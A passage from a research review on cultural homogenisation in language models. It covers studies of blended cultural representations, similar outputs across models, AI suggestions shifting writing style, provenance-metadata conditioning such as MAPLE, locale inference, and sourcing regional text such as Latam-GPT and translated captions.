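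The profiles of the test languages became very similar after training in one language but stayed more distinct after training in four. With four, the pattern of similarities between them was also closer to that between the countries in the survey. More varied content can't explain the difference, because the sentences in the four languages were translations of each other. However, the models' answers matched those of real people poorly before and after training, so even the more distinct profiles didn't represent any of the cultures well.

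### Mixing up cultures inside models

Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, looked for homogenisation in the internal computations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, Aya Expanse and Qwen2.5. They had each model answer questions about everyday life in a country, then copied its internal numbers from the answer into a second prompt that made it list related concepts. Their cultural flattening score measures how many of one country's distinctive concepts also appear in the lists for another.

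High scores were mostly between neighbouring or similar countries. In Llama 3.1, for instance, many concepts distinctive of China also appeared for South Korea. The score gives little weight to concepts that all countries share, but it can't distinguish a model's confusion of two cultures from real similarity between them, and China and South Korea have long borrowed from each other.

Cultures on which the models had little information, such as those of Assam and Ethiopia, had weak connections to others. Yu and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge rather than fairness. A model with almost no distinctive information about Ethiopia has little to mix up with information about another country. A low flattening score is therefore a good sign only when the model has plenty of information about the culture.

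They also gave the models multiple-choice questions in which the wrong options were right answers for other countries. A question about a popular family game in China might include the Korean game yutnori or Monopoly as a wrong option. In one version, one wrong option came from a country whose main language has a lot of text. In another, it came from the same region as the right answer. The table shows how often the models chose these options, compared with the average rate for the other two wrong options.

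| Model | Country with a well-documented language | Other wrong options | Country in the same region | Other wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 19% | 18% | 20% | 18% |
| Aya Expanse | 18% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 | 20% | 16% | 20% | 16% |

The differences are statistically significant overall but small. Yu and colleagues interpret the preference for well-documented languages as Western dominance, although the countries grouped under those languages include Algeria, China, Iran and Mexico as well as Spain, Britain and the United States. The results suggest a mild tendency to confuse a country with its neighbours or with countries whose languages have more text. They are weak evidence that Western culture in particular displaces others.

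### How alike models' answers are

Models that learn from similar text may end up with the same defaults. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 prompts with no single right answer and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a social media page.

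These scores look extreme next to those for answers to different prompts, which are usually between 0.1 and 0.2. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same prompt will share a topic and vocabulary. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with settings meant to increase variety. The models do repeat ideas, but much less than the comparison with different prompts implied.

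For one prompt, which asked for a metaphor involving time, Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted the answers by what each compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90% mentioned a river. People have commonly compared time to a river since antiquity, so it isn't clear whether the models are narrower than human writers or just reflect them. Neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online but suspected that most submissions came from language models.

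Rewording the prompt to ask for unusual imagery helped somewhat. In the researchers' own tests, it cut the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but didn't reliably increase the number of different ideas. Jiang and colleagues took their prompts from requests in English, so their results concern sameness in general and provide little evidence on whether models give Argentines and Spaniards the same answer.

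### Whether people become more alike

A model can give everyone the same answer without changing what anyone does. The best evidence that models also affect people's writing comes from Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own countries. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 randomly chosen participants received suggestions from GPT-4o that they could accept with one key.

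The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts that contain words from the same model will be more alike, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, but moved American writing towards unassisted Indian writing by only 0.12.

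A simple program could tell whether the writer was Indian or American with 90.6% accuracy from unassisted texts and 83.5% from assisted ones. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The emails contained no favourite foods or festivals that could reveal the writer's nationality, so the suggestions seem to have affected style as well as subject matter. Some assisted texts were also less detailed. One unassisted text about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while an assisted one described family gatherings, gifts and warmth.

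The effect on style is plausible, but its size is less certain than the study's statistics suggest. The main significance test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them. Indian participants also took more of their text from the suggestions (53%, against 42% for Americans), so part of their larger shift may come from heavier use. Agarwal and colleagues regard this heavier use as a cultural difference that belongs in the result. That is reasonable for predicting the effect in practice, but the result then doesn't show how much of the shift comes from the model's Western defaults.

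Evidence that people's preferences changed is much weaker. Among Indians, 54% (13 of 24) wrote about an Indian public figure without suggestions, compared with 44% (16 of 36) with them. The proportion who wrote about Christmas barely differed. The study also ended when participants finished writing, so it can't show whether they kept any new habits.

Similar wording doesn't necessarily mean similar ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied programs that people submitted to contests on the website Kaggle. The code became more alike in wording as AI assistants spread, but Burtch found no evidence that the contestants' approaches did. This is somewhat reassuring for problem-solving but less so for culture, because style and wording are part of what makes cultures different. For example, an email can keep its meaning but lose the deference that an Indian employee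 would normally show.

Homogenisation could also build up if models learn from text that earlier models helped to write. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) studies this with a mathematical model of writers and an AI assistant. Whether the writers converge on one norm depends on whether they share an assistant or each have a personalised one, and on whether the assistant learns from their writing.

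In the school calendar example, suppose a model that always writes September produces half of the next corpus. If people keep writing as before, the share of March falls from 20% to 10% and stays there in later rounds, as long as models still write half the text. The loop lowers it further only if models write more of the text or people start to write September themselves. People won't get their own school's start date wrong for long, but they could more easily adopt a foreign default for how to write a condolence letter or plan a wedding.

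*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a study of AI and the Chinese language Hakka, treats the existing experiments as evidence for plausible mechanisms and not as proof that minority languages decline. Poor AI support might lead Hakka speakers to switch to a larger language and write less in Hakka. But AI could also help them produce more text in Hakka without making it much more uniform.

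### Shared knowledge, borrowing and harmful norms

Limiting what models share between cultures would also have drawbacks. Someone who asks about malaria in Yoruba needs medical knowledge that exists mostly in other languages. Sharing also helps languages with little text, since Longpre and colleagues found that a model needs less text in a language when it can draw on others.

Sharing may even make local knowledge easier to reach. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares general and local questions in English and in local languages to separate a model's command of a language from its access to local knowledge. In an invented example, a model gets 80% of general questions right in English and 65% in Swahili, and 60% of questions about Kenya right in English and 55% in Swahili. Switching to Swahili lowers accuracy by 15 points on general questions but only 5 on Kenyan ones, so after allowing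 for the model's weaker Swahili, the switch improves access to Kenyan knowledge by 10 points.

The study found such an advantage in nearly all settings, across 13 places and roughly 80 models. Better general ability in a language could therefore improve local answers too. This fits with Han and colleagues' results if the effect depends on what a model shares across languages. Sharing the ability to read and reason helps speakers of small languages, but sharing answers to local questions harms them. Current alignment methods seem to increase both kinds of sharing.

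Defenders of shared defaults can also point out that cultures have always borrowed from each other. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions chose Christmas as their favourite festival, and India has more than 25 million Christians. Counting every such text as a loss of Indian culture would be absurd. Participants who saw suggestions also accepted only 12% of them, so they weren't simply taking whatever the model offered.

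This is a good argument against treating all similarity as harm, but a less convincing defence of a single default. People usually borrow from several places and adapt what they take, whereas a widely used model offers everyone the same suggestion. Indian writers who wanted to name an Indian celebrity had to keep typing through a series of suggested foreign ones, and the first suggestion never matched the person they chose.

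Equal representation can also make portrayals of cultures less varied. When Veselovsky and colleagues had models write short stories, naming the user's country made the stories more alike. Average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for one Gemma model, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. An AI judge also found the stories more stereotypical. Adjusting the models' internal numbers instead of naming the country kept the stories varied and reduced the stereotypes.

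The derivation also applies within each country. About 80% of Indians are Hindu. If Indian text about weddings has the same proportions, a model given only the reader's nationality will describe a Hindu ceremony to Indian Muslims and Christians too. Giving each country an equal share of the corpus doesn't fix this, because the model still defaults to a majority, now India's instead of the world's. Repeating old text to fill a small country's share may also make the model describe that country's customs as they were when the text was written.

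Some norms also harm people within the culture that holds them. India banned dowries in 1961, but many families still pay them. A model needs this information to explain Indian weddings or to help a bride whose in-laws demand money, but it doesn't need to recommend a dowry when someone asks for help with a wedding budget. Developers can keep the information in the pretraining text and decide in post-training what the model should recommend. However, a model trained on text that treats dowries as normal may also come to treat them that way.

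Hershcovich and colleagues describe this as a conflict between respecting cultures' values and protecting people those values hurt, and they don't claim to resolve it. They advise developers to work with members of the culture, who can best judge which parts of it others may challenge. But members of a culture disagree about this too, and the people a norm harms often have the least say in who speaks for the culture.

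## Marking texts with their place of origin

In the school calendar example, reweighting only moved errors between Spaniards and Argentines because the model had no information about which country a question concerned. Developers often know where their training texts came from, since a web crawl records the address of every page, but they usually train models on the text alone. They could instead put this information, called provenance metadata, in front of each text during training. One model could then hold several local answers and choose between them when it is given the place a question concerns.

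Without such marks, a model's probability for an answer a to a question q is an average over places c:

P(a | q) = Σ P(c | q) × P(a | q, c).

If 80% of the school calendar texts come from Spain and 20% from Argentina, averaging over them gives September a probability of 80% as the start of the school year. But every text marked "Argentina" gives March, so the model can learn to give March a probability close to 100% when a text or question carries that mark. A country's share of the corpus then no longer decides which answer is most probable, though it still affects how well the model learns that country's answer.

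Wrong marks cause the most errors for countries with few texts. Suppose 10% of each country's texts carry the other country's mark. Out of every 100 texts, 18 from Argentina and 8 from Spain then carry the Argentine mark, and the probability of March under that mark falls to 69%. If 20% of the marks are wrong, the Argentine mark covers 16 texts from each country, so March and September are equally likely under it, while September still has a probability of 94% under the Spanish mark.

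### What a marked document looks like

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on news articles with three added fields: the web address, the country and the continent. A document in this format, with invented content, looks like this:

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| URL | news.example/ng/education/0412 |
| COUNTRY | Nigeria |
| CONTINENT | Africa |
| TITLE | Schools prepare for the new term |
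| CONTENT | Pupils in Lagos return to class on Monday... |

The model processes the fields as ordinary text before predicting the article, so it can learn that the month when "the new term" starts depends on the address. When someone later asks a question, the application puts the same fields in front of the question.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, had already put web addresses in front of English web pages, but to make training more efficient. Their model with 1.6 billion parameters did as well on ten general tests as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. Replacing each address with a random string worked equally well, so for this purpose the labels only had to show which documents belonged together. Users could not choose local answers with random strings, because they would not know which string stands for Nigeria.

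### The MAPLE experiment

Mukherjee and colleagues used English news from 18 countries, including Nigeria, India, Jamaica, Ireland and the United States. All the text and questions are in English, so a change in a model's answer can't come from a change of language. They trained models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters from scratch, each on 41.9 billion tokens. At each size, they compared a model trained on articles with the three fields to one trained on the same articles without them.

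They also built a multiple-choice test, LocalNewsQA, with 18,700 questions on 17 of the countries. Most of the questions name the country, but 1,700 leave it out and have a different right answer in each of two countries. One asks which agency publishes the census, and the options include both countries' agencies. An AI model wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only those whose answers a program could match to published sources. Three people then checked a sample of 100, and the majority accepted 96. Some of the questions that leave out the country still hint at it. One about kindergartens, meant to apply to both Canada and the United States, mentions "a province", which points to Canada.

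For each of the 1,700 pairs, the researchers asked a model the question twice, once with each country in the prompt. The model passed if it preferred the answer from the country in the prompt both times. The table shows how often the models passed.

| Model size | Locale not supplied | Locale supplied, no marks in training | Locale supplied, marks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0% | 6.04% | 7.78% |
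| 3 billion parameters | 0% | 21.36% | 24.13% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model that gets the same prompt twice gives the same answer. The effect of marking is the difference between the last two columns, which is 1.74 percentage points for the smaller model (about 30 more pairs out of 1,700) and 2.77 for the larger (about 47 more).

Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise that the gain grows with model size, but in relative terms it shrinks, from 29% more correct switches in the smaller models to 13% more in the larger ones. The larger models also had a more explicit prompt, which told them to answer for the named country and not for a different one, so the two sizes aren't strictly comparable. Each model was trained only once, and two runs of the same recipe could differ by a point or two. The direction of the effect is plausible, but these results don't show whether the effect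 would be larger or smaller in a model of the size people use.

The switching rates should also be compared with chance, because a model whose preferences changed at random when the country changed would pass on up to a quarter of the pairs. Accuracy is better evidence that the models used the locale sensibly. On the questions that leave out the country, the marked 3-billion-parameter model, given the locale, scored 9.2 points higher than the unmarked model without it. That difference combines the benefit of marking with the benefit of being told the country.

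Telling the model the country probably accounts for most of this effect. Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary model of similar size, switched correctly on 25.3% of the pairs when the researchers added the locale to its prompt. It was trained on far more text than the MAPLE models, but that text wasn't marked with its place of origin. On questions that already named the country, the added fields lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by 3.7 points and that of another ordinary model, from the Llama family, by 8.5, perhaps because the format was unfamiliar.

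### Web addresses and missing continents

Mukherjee and colleagues trained more 1-billion-parameter models on different combinations of the three fields to find out which mattered. The web address alone gave nearly the full benefit. Country or continent names helped less than the address and added little when combined with it. About 43% of the addresses contain a country code, and the rest still identify the publisher. A model can therefore learn that a newspaper is Kenyan from its articles, even if its address ends in .com.

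This is useful for developers because software often can't determine a page's country from its address, and they can keep the address without knowing the country. However, the researchers compared the fields by how well the models predicted news articles, not by how often they switched answers. An address also reveals a publisher's style and favourite subjects, so part of its advantage may have nothing to do with place.

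Marking texts with their place of origin helped a single model work for several regions. At 1 billion parameters, a model trained on marked texts from all four continents predicted each continent's news better than one trained without the marks. It did nearly as well as models trained on a single continent, although each of those was trained on much more text from its own region.

But marks couldn't make up for missing text. When the researchers left one continent out of training, the models became worse at predicting news from that continent, with or without marks. A model trained on no text about Ghana's school system has no Ghanaian answer to select, even if the prompt clearly names Ghana.

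The experiment also did not balance the continents. The collection has about 10 million articles from America, 7.5 million from Asia, 5.6 million from Europe and 4 million from Africa, and the researchers mixed them before drawing the training text. The results therefore show the effect of marking on an uneven corpus. A developer could combine the two methods, using reweighting to train the model more on African text and marks to help it apply what it learned in the right context.

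### When the mark is missing

A model that has always seen marks can do worse without them. Gao and colleagues' ordinary model averaged 55.7% on their ten tests, but a model trained only on marked text averaged 50.3% when the questions had no marks. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar pattern in an extra pair of models with 1 billion parameters (lower perplexity is better):

| Training | Perplexity on marked articles | Perplexity on unmarked articles |
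|---|---|---|
| With marks | 9.33 | 10.45 |
| Without marks | 9.85 | 9.97 |

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) offers an explanation based on experiments with artificial text. A model that can read the context from a mark gets less practice at inferring it from the text, and becomes worse at inferring it from short prompts. This could be a serious loss for questions about culture. Someone who asks what to wear to a *mehndi* has strongly hinted at the kind of wedding, and the model should be able to use that hint.

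Gao and colleagues solved the problem for general use by removing the addresses for the last 10% of training, which raised the average without marks to 56.7%, above the ordinary model's. The marks still had an effect afterwards. Putting the address of a trivia website in front of common-sense questions raised accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9%. Nobody seems to have tested whether this final phase also preserves a model's ability to choose between countries' answers, but it adds so little work that a developer who marks a corpus should probably include it.

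### Markers in post-training

Sahu and colleagues tried marking texts later, in post-training. Their markers were the labels from their audit, including the place a text describes, and a label for the user's task. Labelling a whole pretraining corpus this way takes a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues report that having a model label their documents by topic took about as much computing time as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Post-training datasets are small enough to make labelling practical.

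The method comes from *Treasure Hunt* (D'souza, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025). Sahu and colleagues put the markers after each request and again before the sample answer, so the model also learned to produce them. They removed all markers from half of the requests and about half of the markers from each example, chosen at random. The model therefore had to practise working out the missing markers, which should make it less dependent on them than a model that always sees them.

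They used this method on a pretrained model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and compared it with the same model trained on the same 3.1 million examples without markers. The table also includes a separate experiment in which they trained a finished model further on cultural examples only. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Test | What it measures | Without markers | With markers | Finished model | After cultural examples only |
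|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Judging whether behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a given country | 65.4 | 73.4 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| BBQ | Answering questions about people without relying on stereotypes | 41.3 | 47.3 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| BLEnD | Knowing facts about everyday life in 16 countries and regions | 30.0 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 32.0 |
| MGSM | Solving school mathematics problems in 11 languages | 55.1 | 55.1 | 60.1 | 55.1 |
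| Global MMLU, short version | Answering academic questions in many languages | 44.9 | 47.2 | 53.5 | 51.9 |

In a typical NormAd story, a guest in Zimbabwe brings pastries to a friend's house, and the model must decide whether this is socially acceptable. Markers raised the score on this test by 8.0 points and on BBQ by 6.0, without lowering the mathematics score. Keeping all the examples and marking them evidently does less damage than training on the cultural ones alone, which lowered the mathematics score and hardly helped on NormAd or BBQ. The two experiments started from different models, though, so their gains aren't directly comparable. On BBQ, even the model with markers still scored almost 20 points below the finished model.

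The NormAd result depends heavily on the test setup. The 8.0-point gain comes from asking the questions in several languages and having the model answer immediately. When the model reasoned step by step first, markers lowered its score.

| Language of the questions | Step-by-step reasoning | Without markers | With markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several | No | 65.4% | 73.4% |
| Several | Yes | 68.6% | 64.7% |
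| English | No | 72.6% | 75.4% |
| English | Yes | 70.6% | 66.9% |

The gain averages 0.8 points over the four settings. Sahu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so such a small difference could easily be due to chance. Markers may help a model give a quick answer but interfere with its reasoning, or the reasoning may supply the same context that the markers do.

Even the favourable setting didn't make the model's accuracy more equal across regions. Accuracy rose for every region, but by 11.4 points for Asia-Pacific countries and only 5.1 for African ones. Africa had the lowest score before and after, and the gap between it and the best region grew from 10.8 to 13.0 points.

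The small loss on BLEnD is easier to understand, because the test measures factual knowledge and markers add no facts. On Amharic questions about Ethiopia, accuracy was 10.4% without markers and 7.7% with them. The marked MAPLE model with 3 billion parameters scored 13.5 points higher on BLEnD than its unmarked counterpart, but only the marked model had the locale fields in its prompt.

### How a model learns where a user is

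Marking training texts with their place of origin helps most when the model also knows the user's locale, and the language of a question is a poor guide to that. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages, without naming a country, on topics such as emergency numbers, the legal drinking age and the start of the tax year. In languages other than English, about half of the responses included the American answer, although it was correct for the language's own countries only 26% of the time. In Spanish, the models gave answers for Spain, Mexico and Argentina too often, and answers for Bolivia, Honduras and Nicaragua too rarely.

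Models often responded by listing several countries' answers. This is reasonable when the locale is unknown, but a list can only include a few of the 20 Spanish-speaking places. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and needlessly added the American one.

Applications can supply the locale themselves. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the service estimates a user's location from the internet address of their connection. It can also use places saved from earlier conversations and, if the user allows it, the device's location. DuckDuckGo passes less to the models in its chat service. By default they get the date, the time zone and the region's usual units of measurement, and users can choose to share their city. A time zone might distinguish Madrid from Buenos Aires, but not from Paris.

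These estimates can be wrong. OpenAI warns that a VPN, which routes a connection through another place, may affect the location. A model that has learned to rely on marks is more vulnerable to such errors. When Mukherjee and colleagues gave the MAPLE models false locations, the marked models became less accurate as the proportion of false locations rose.

Even a correct location may not be the relevant one. An Argentine living in Madrid needs the Spanish date when she asks when her children's school starts. If she wants help with a speech for her sister's wedding in Córdoba, Argentina, she needs Argentine customs, but the city's name alone doesn't identify the country because Spain also has a Córdoba. An application can reasonably start from the user's location for emergency numbers and tax deadlines, but it is safer to ask which country's customs apply.

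Naming the country doesn't fully solve the problem either. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their questions with the locale stated and looked at the remaining errors. Among models that were right more than 70% of the time, the more accurate ones tended to give the American answer in a larger share of their errors. They also made fewer errors overall, so they didn't necessarily give more American answers.

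### Stereotypes by country

A model learns to associate a mark with whatever the texts carrying it have in common, including an imbalance in what they cover. In samples from MAPLE's corpus, 76% of the African articles were about development and society, compared with 57% to 63% of those from other continents. A model could learn from this that a story set in Kenya should involve a development project. If state media supply much of a country's text, the model will also associate the mark with the government's view. Web addresses are better than country names in this respect because they let the model distinguish a ministry's website from an independent newspaper's.

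Mukherjee and colleagues warn that metadata could reinforce crude geographic stereotypes. They advise developers to treat it as context, not as a substitute for a person's identity or values. Veselovsky and colleagues found that stories became more alike and more stereotyped when the prompt named a country, which suggests that models can stereotype by country even when their training texts aren't marked with their origin.

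The risk is greatest for values, where people in the same country disagree. Mukherjee and colleagues had their models answer World Values Survey questions for 15 countries and placed the answers on the survey's cultural map. With marks and a locale, the 3-billion-parameter model's answers were on average 2.6 units from the requested country's real position, compared with 5.8 for the model without either. But the right country was among the three nearest to the model's answers in only 3 of the 15 cases, with or without marks, which is no better than guessing. The marks seem to have moved the answers towards the middle of the map, where they are closer to most countries, without making them distinctively Kenyan or Irish. An application that presented such answers as a country's values would give users much the same views whichever country they chose.

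## Finding more text for cultures with little of it

Reweighting and marking only help a model use text that already exists. Suppose a cultural group has 0.1 billion tokens of text, and a developer wants it to fill 10% of a 100-billion-token training run. The model would have to train on the same text 100 times to reach 10 billion tokens. The benefit of repetition falls quickly after about four passes, and four passes would fill only 0.4% of the run. To reach 10% with no more than four passes, the developer needs 2.5 billion tokens of different text, which is 2.4 billion more than the group has.

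Even relatively well-documented small languages run into this limit. HiTZ's *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2 FP8*, which describes a Basque model, reports a Basque corpus of 4.2 billion tokens. If Basque made up 10% of the training data, a 100-billion-token run would go through that corpus about 2.4 times, and a trillion-token run would go through it about 24 times.

Developers can get more text in several ways, which differ in cost and in how closely the text reflects the culture:

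| Source | Cost | Authenticity | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by community members | High per word | High | Too little text for pretraining |
| Local publishers and archives | Scanning, licences and negotiation | High, but mostly formal writing | Large countries and institutions dominate |
| Translation from English | Low | Low | Adds languages without adding cultures |
| Translation into English | Low | Keeps facts, loses style | Adds nothing that nobody has written down |
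| Text generated by a model | Very low | Depends on the source material | Repeats the model's own defaults |

### Asking people to write

A large multilingual community wrote the Aya Dataset, a collection of post-training prompts and answers in more than 60 languages. Sahu and colleagues labelled 134,000 of its prompts and found cultural content in 68% of them, compared with 12% of prompts in Dolci Instruct, a standard post-training dataset. They conclude that the share of cultural content depends on how developers source their data rather than on how many languages it covers.

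The comparison exaggerates the difference, because about 42% of the labelled Dolci prompts are about mathematics. Even among Dolci's humanities and arts prompts, only 49% had cultural content. The Aya volunteers' 68% is close to the 65% found for ordinary web pages using the same labels. Community writing is therefore about as likely to have cultural content as web text, but it comes as requests and answers, the form needed for post-training.

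It can't supply enough text for pretraining. The dataset has about 204,000 examples, which would total 41 million tokens if they averaged 200 tokens each. The group in the opening example lacks nearly 60 times as much, or 1.6 billion words at 1.5 tokens per word. A thousand people each writing 1,000 words a day would need more than four years to produce that much text, and at five US cents a word it would cost $80 million.

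Commissioned writing makes more sense for knowledge that nobody has written down, or for a few thousand good examples in post-training. People asked to represent their culture will readily think of festivals. One Aya prompt, for example, asks about the festival of Baisakh Purnima and the significance of visiting Lumbini, the Buddha's birthplace. But they may not think to explain how to turn down an invitation politely, because it is obvious to them.

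### Archives and regional projects

Libraries, newspapers and universities hold far more text than volunteers can write, and much of it isn't on the open web. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates Latam-GPT, a large attempt to collect such text for Latin America. According to Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT*, universities, foundations, libraries, government bodies and civil society organisations contributed data. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* mentions court decisions, library records and textbooks among that data. These sources can teach a model a good deal about Peruvian law or Chilean history, but much less about how people there joke or console a friend.

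The developers continued the pretraining of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, then taught it to follow instructions. According to the team's model card on Hugging Face, the added corpus has about 297 billion tokens, with data from 20 countries and help from more than 75 institutions. The countries include Cuba and Puerto Rico but not Haiti or Jamaica, although the project is meant to represent the Caribbean too. The card lists only Spanish, Portuguese and English as supported languages, so this version probably won't work well in Quechua or Guarani.

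The team released the model's weights on 1 June 2026. According to the model card, the corpus and a catalogue of its sources will follow. Outsiders need both to check how the text divides among countries. Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region* reports that Brazil and Mexico contributed most of the material for an earlier version with 70 billion tokens. About half of Latin Americans live in those two countries, so their share may be roughly proportional to population. A proportional split would still leave Bolivia and Honduras with little text.

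The project is still looking for computing power. In October 2026, TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reported that Microsoft would provide $250,000 in cloud computing credits until February 2027. The agreement doesn't settle the terms on which others may modify or reuse the model.

An early independent test, *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, compared LatamGPT with Meta's own instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 and with two newer, smaller models. CHOCLO and Trueque test knowledge of Latin American culture, MMLU-ProX tests academic reasoning, and MGSM tests school mathematics. All questions were in Spanish, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

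| Test | Latam-GPT (70 billion parameters) | Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | Qwen3.6 (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

The regional corpus can account for at most 1.9 points of Latam-GPT's lead on CHOCLO, which is its margin over Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 also lacked that corpus, yet it beat Gemma 4 by 6.3 points, so most of Latam-GPT's lead over the newer models must have another cause, perhaps its size. The researcher who ran the test attributes the lead to the corpus, and argues that facts about Chilean dishes or Peruvian traditions were never in the newer models' training data. Even the comparison with Llama 3.1 may favour Latam-GPT, because CENIA developed CHOCLO as part of the same effort. On Trueque, the gap of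 2.6 points is only 13 questions out of 500 and could be due to chance.

The losses on general tests are much larger. The researcher suspects that the model forgot some of what it knew as it learned the new text, a well-known risk of continued pretraining. Meta may also have done the instruction stage better. Testing the version from between the two stages could separate these explanations, but the team hasn't released it.

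The question of whether local text improves local knowledge also applies to other regional models. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) tested models on cultural questions in Spanish. GPT-4.1-mini answered 88.0% correctly for Spain and 81.5% for Latin America, and PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, did no better than medium-sized general models. AI Singapore's *Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B* describes a publicly funded model for Southeast Asia with about 200 billion tokens of added text in 11 languages. It lists the text only by language, so readers can't tell how much of the Malay comes from Malaysia rather than Singapore or Brunei.

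Collecting regional text could still be useful despite the Latam-GPT results. The corpus could outlast the model, because other developers could include it in pretraining from the start, when a model is less likely to lose its general abilities. They could also let a model look up facts in it when someone asks a question.

### The direction of translation

Translation is an inexpensive way to get more text, but what it adds depends on its direction. American web pages translated into Quechua give a model more Quechua, but they still describe Thanksgiving and the US tax system. A model can learn about Bolivian weddings from Bolivian pages translated into English. Of the four dimensions of culture, translation into English keeps what people write about and much of what they take for granted, but loses their linguistic form.

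In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested translating captions into English for models that match images to captions. These models turn images and captions into lists of numbers and learn to make the lists similar when an image and a caption belong together. Developers had commonly kept only images with English captions. Pouget and colleagues compared that approach with using images from the whole web, once with their original captions and once with all captions machine-translated into English. They trained three models on each dataset, each on 10 billion image–caption pairs.

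The table shows average accuracy in percent. The last column gives the difference between the translated global data and the English-only data in percentage points.

| Test | English captions only | Global, original captions | Global, translated into English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.84 | 46.18 | 49.46 | +5.62 |
| Household objects in 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.52 | 48.82 | 49.96 | +1.44 |
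| Everyday objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.82 | 92.00 | 92.84 | +1.02 |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages (MaRVL) | 68.30 | 69.09 | 69.96 | +1.66 |
| ImageNet, a standard test with mostly Western images | 70.36 | 66.81 | 68.23 | −2.13 |

All five differences are statistically significant. The English-only models also tended to confuse foreign landmarks with similar ones in English-speaking countries, for example labelling the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto.

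On Dollar Street, the translated data improved accuracy most for poor households, narrowing the gap between the richest and poorest groups from 32.5 to 27.4 points. But results on MaRVL hardly changed for Tamil and Swahili.

The models trained on original captions did worse than those trained on translations, partly because the tests use English names for objects and landmarks. So Pouget and colleagues also tested the image half of the models alone. They gave a simple classifier up to 25 example images per country and had it guess where other images came from. It was right 23.2% of the time with the English-only models, 37.1% with the original captions and 36.5% with the translated ones. The images' origin affected what the models learned from images far more than the captions' language did.

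This is good evidence that translation into English can preserve cultural content, but the result may not carry over fully to language models. When a program translates a caption badly, a model trained on images and captions still has the picture of the Iranian tower or the Nigerian stove. A language model has only the words, so if the translation turns the Indian snack *vada* into "doughnut", the model has no picture to correct the mistake. Pouget and colleagues advise translating carefully to avoid losing cultural context.

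The loss on ImageNet was also largely avoidable. Pouget and colleagues trained another model on a mix of five parts English data to one part translated global data. It scored 46.43% on landmarks, a gain of 2.6 points, and 70.28% on ImageNet, almost no loss.

*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) shows that translated data can even improve results on ImageNet. The researchers started with 128 million image–caption pairs from the web, about a third of them in English, and used a model to keep the pairs whose captions best matched their images. The filter selected mostly English pairs when the captions were left in their original languages, but mostly pairs from other languages when every caption was first translated into English.

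| Training data | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|
| English captions only, filtered | 28.3% | 66.6% |
| Original captions, filtered | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| Same images, captions then translated | 30.4% | 66.8% |
| Captions translated, then filtered | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Second and fourth datasets combined | 33.6% | 72.5% |

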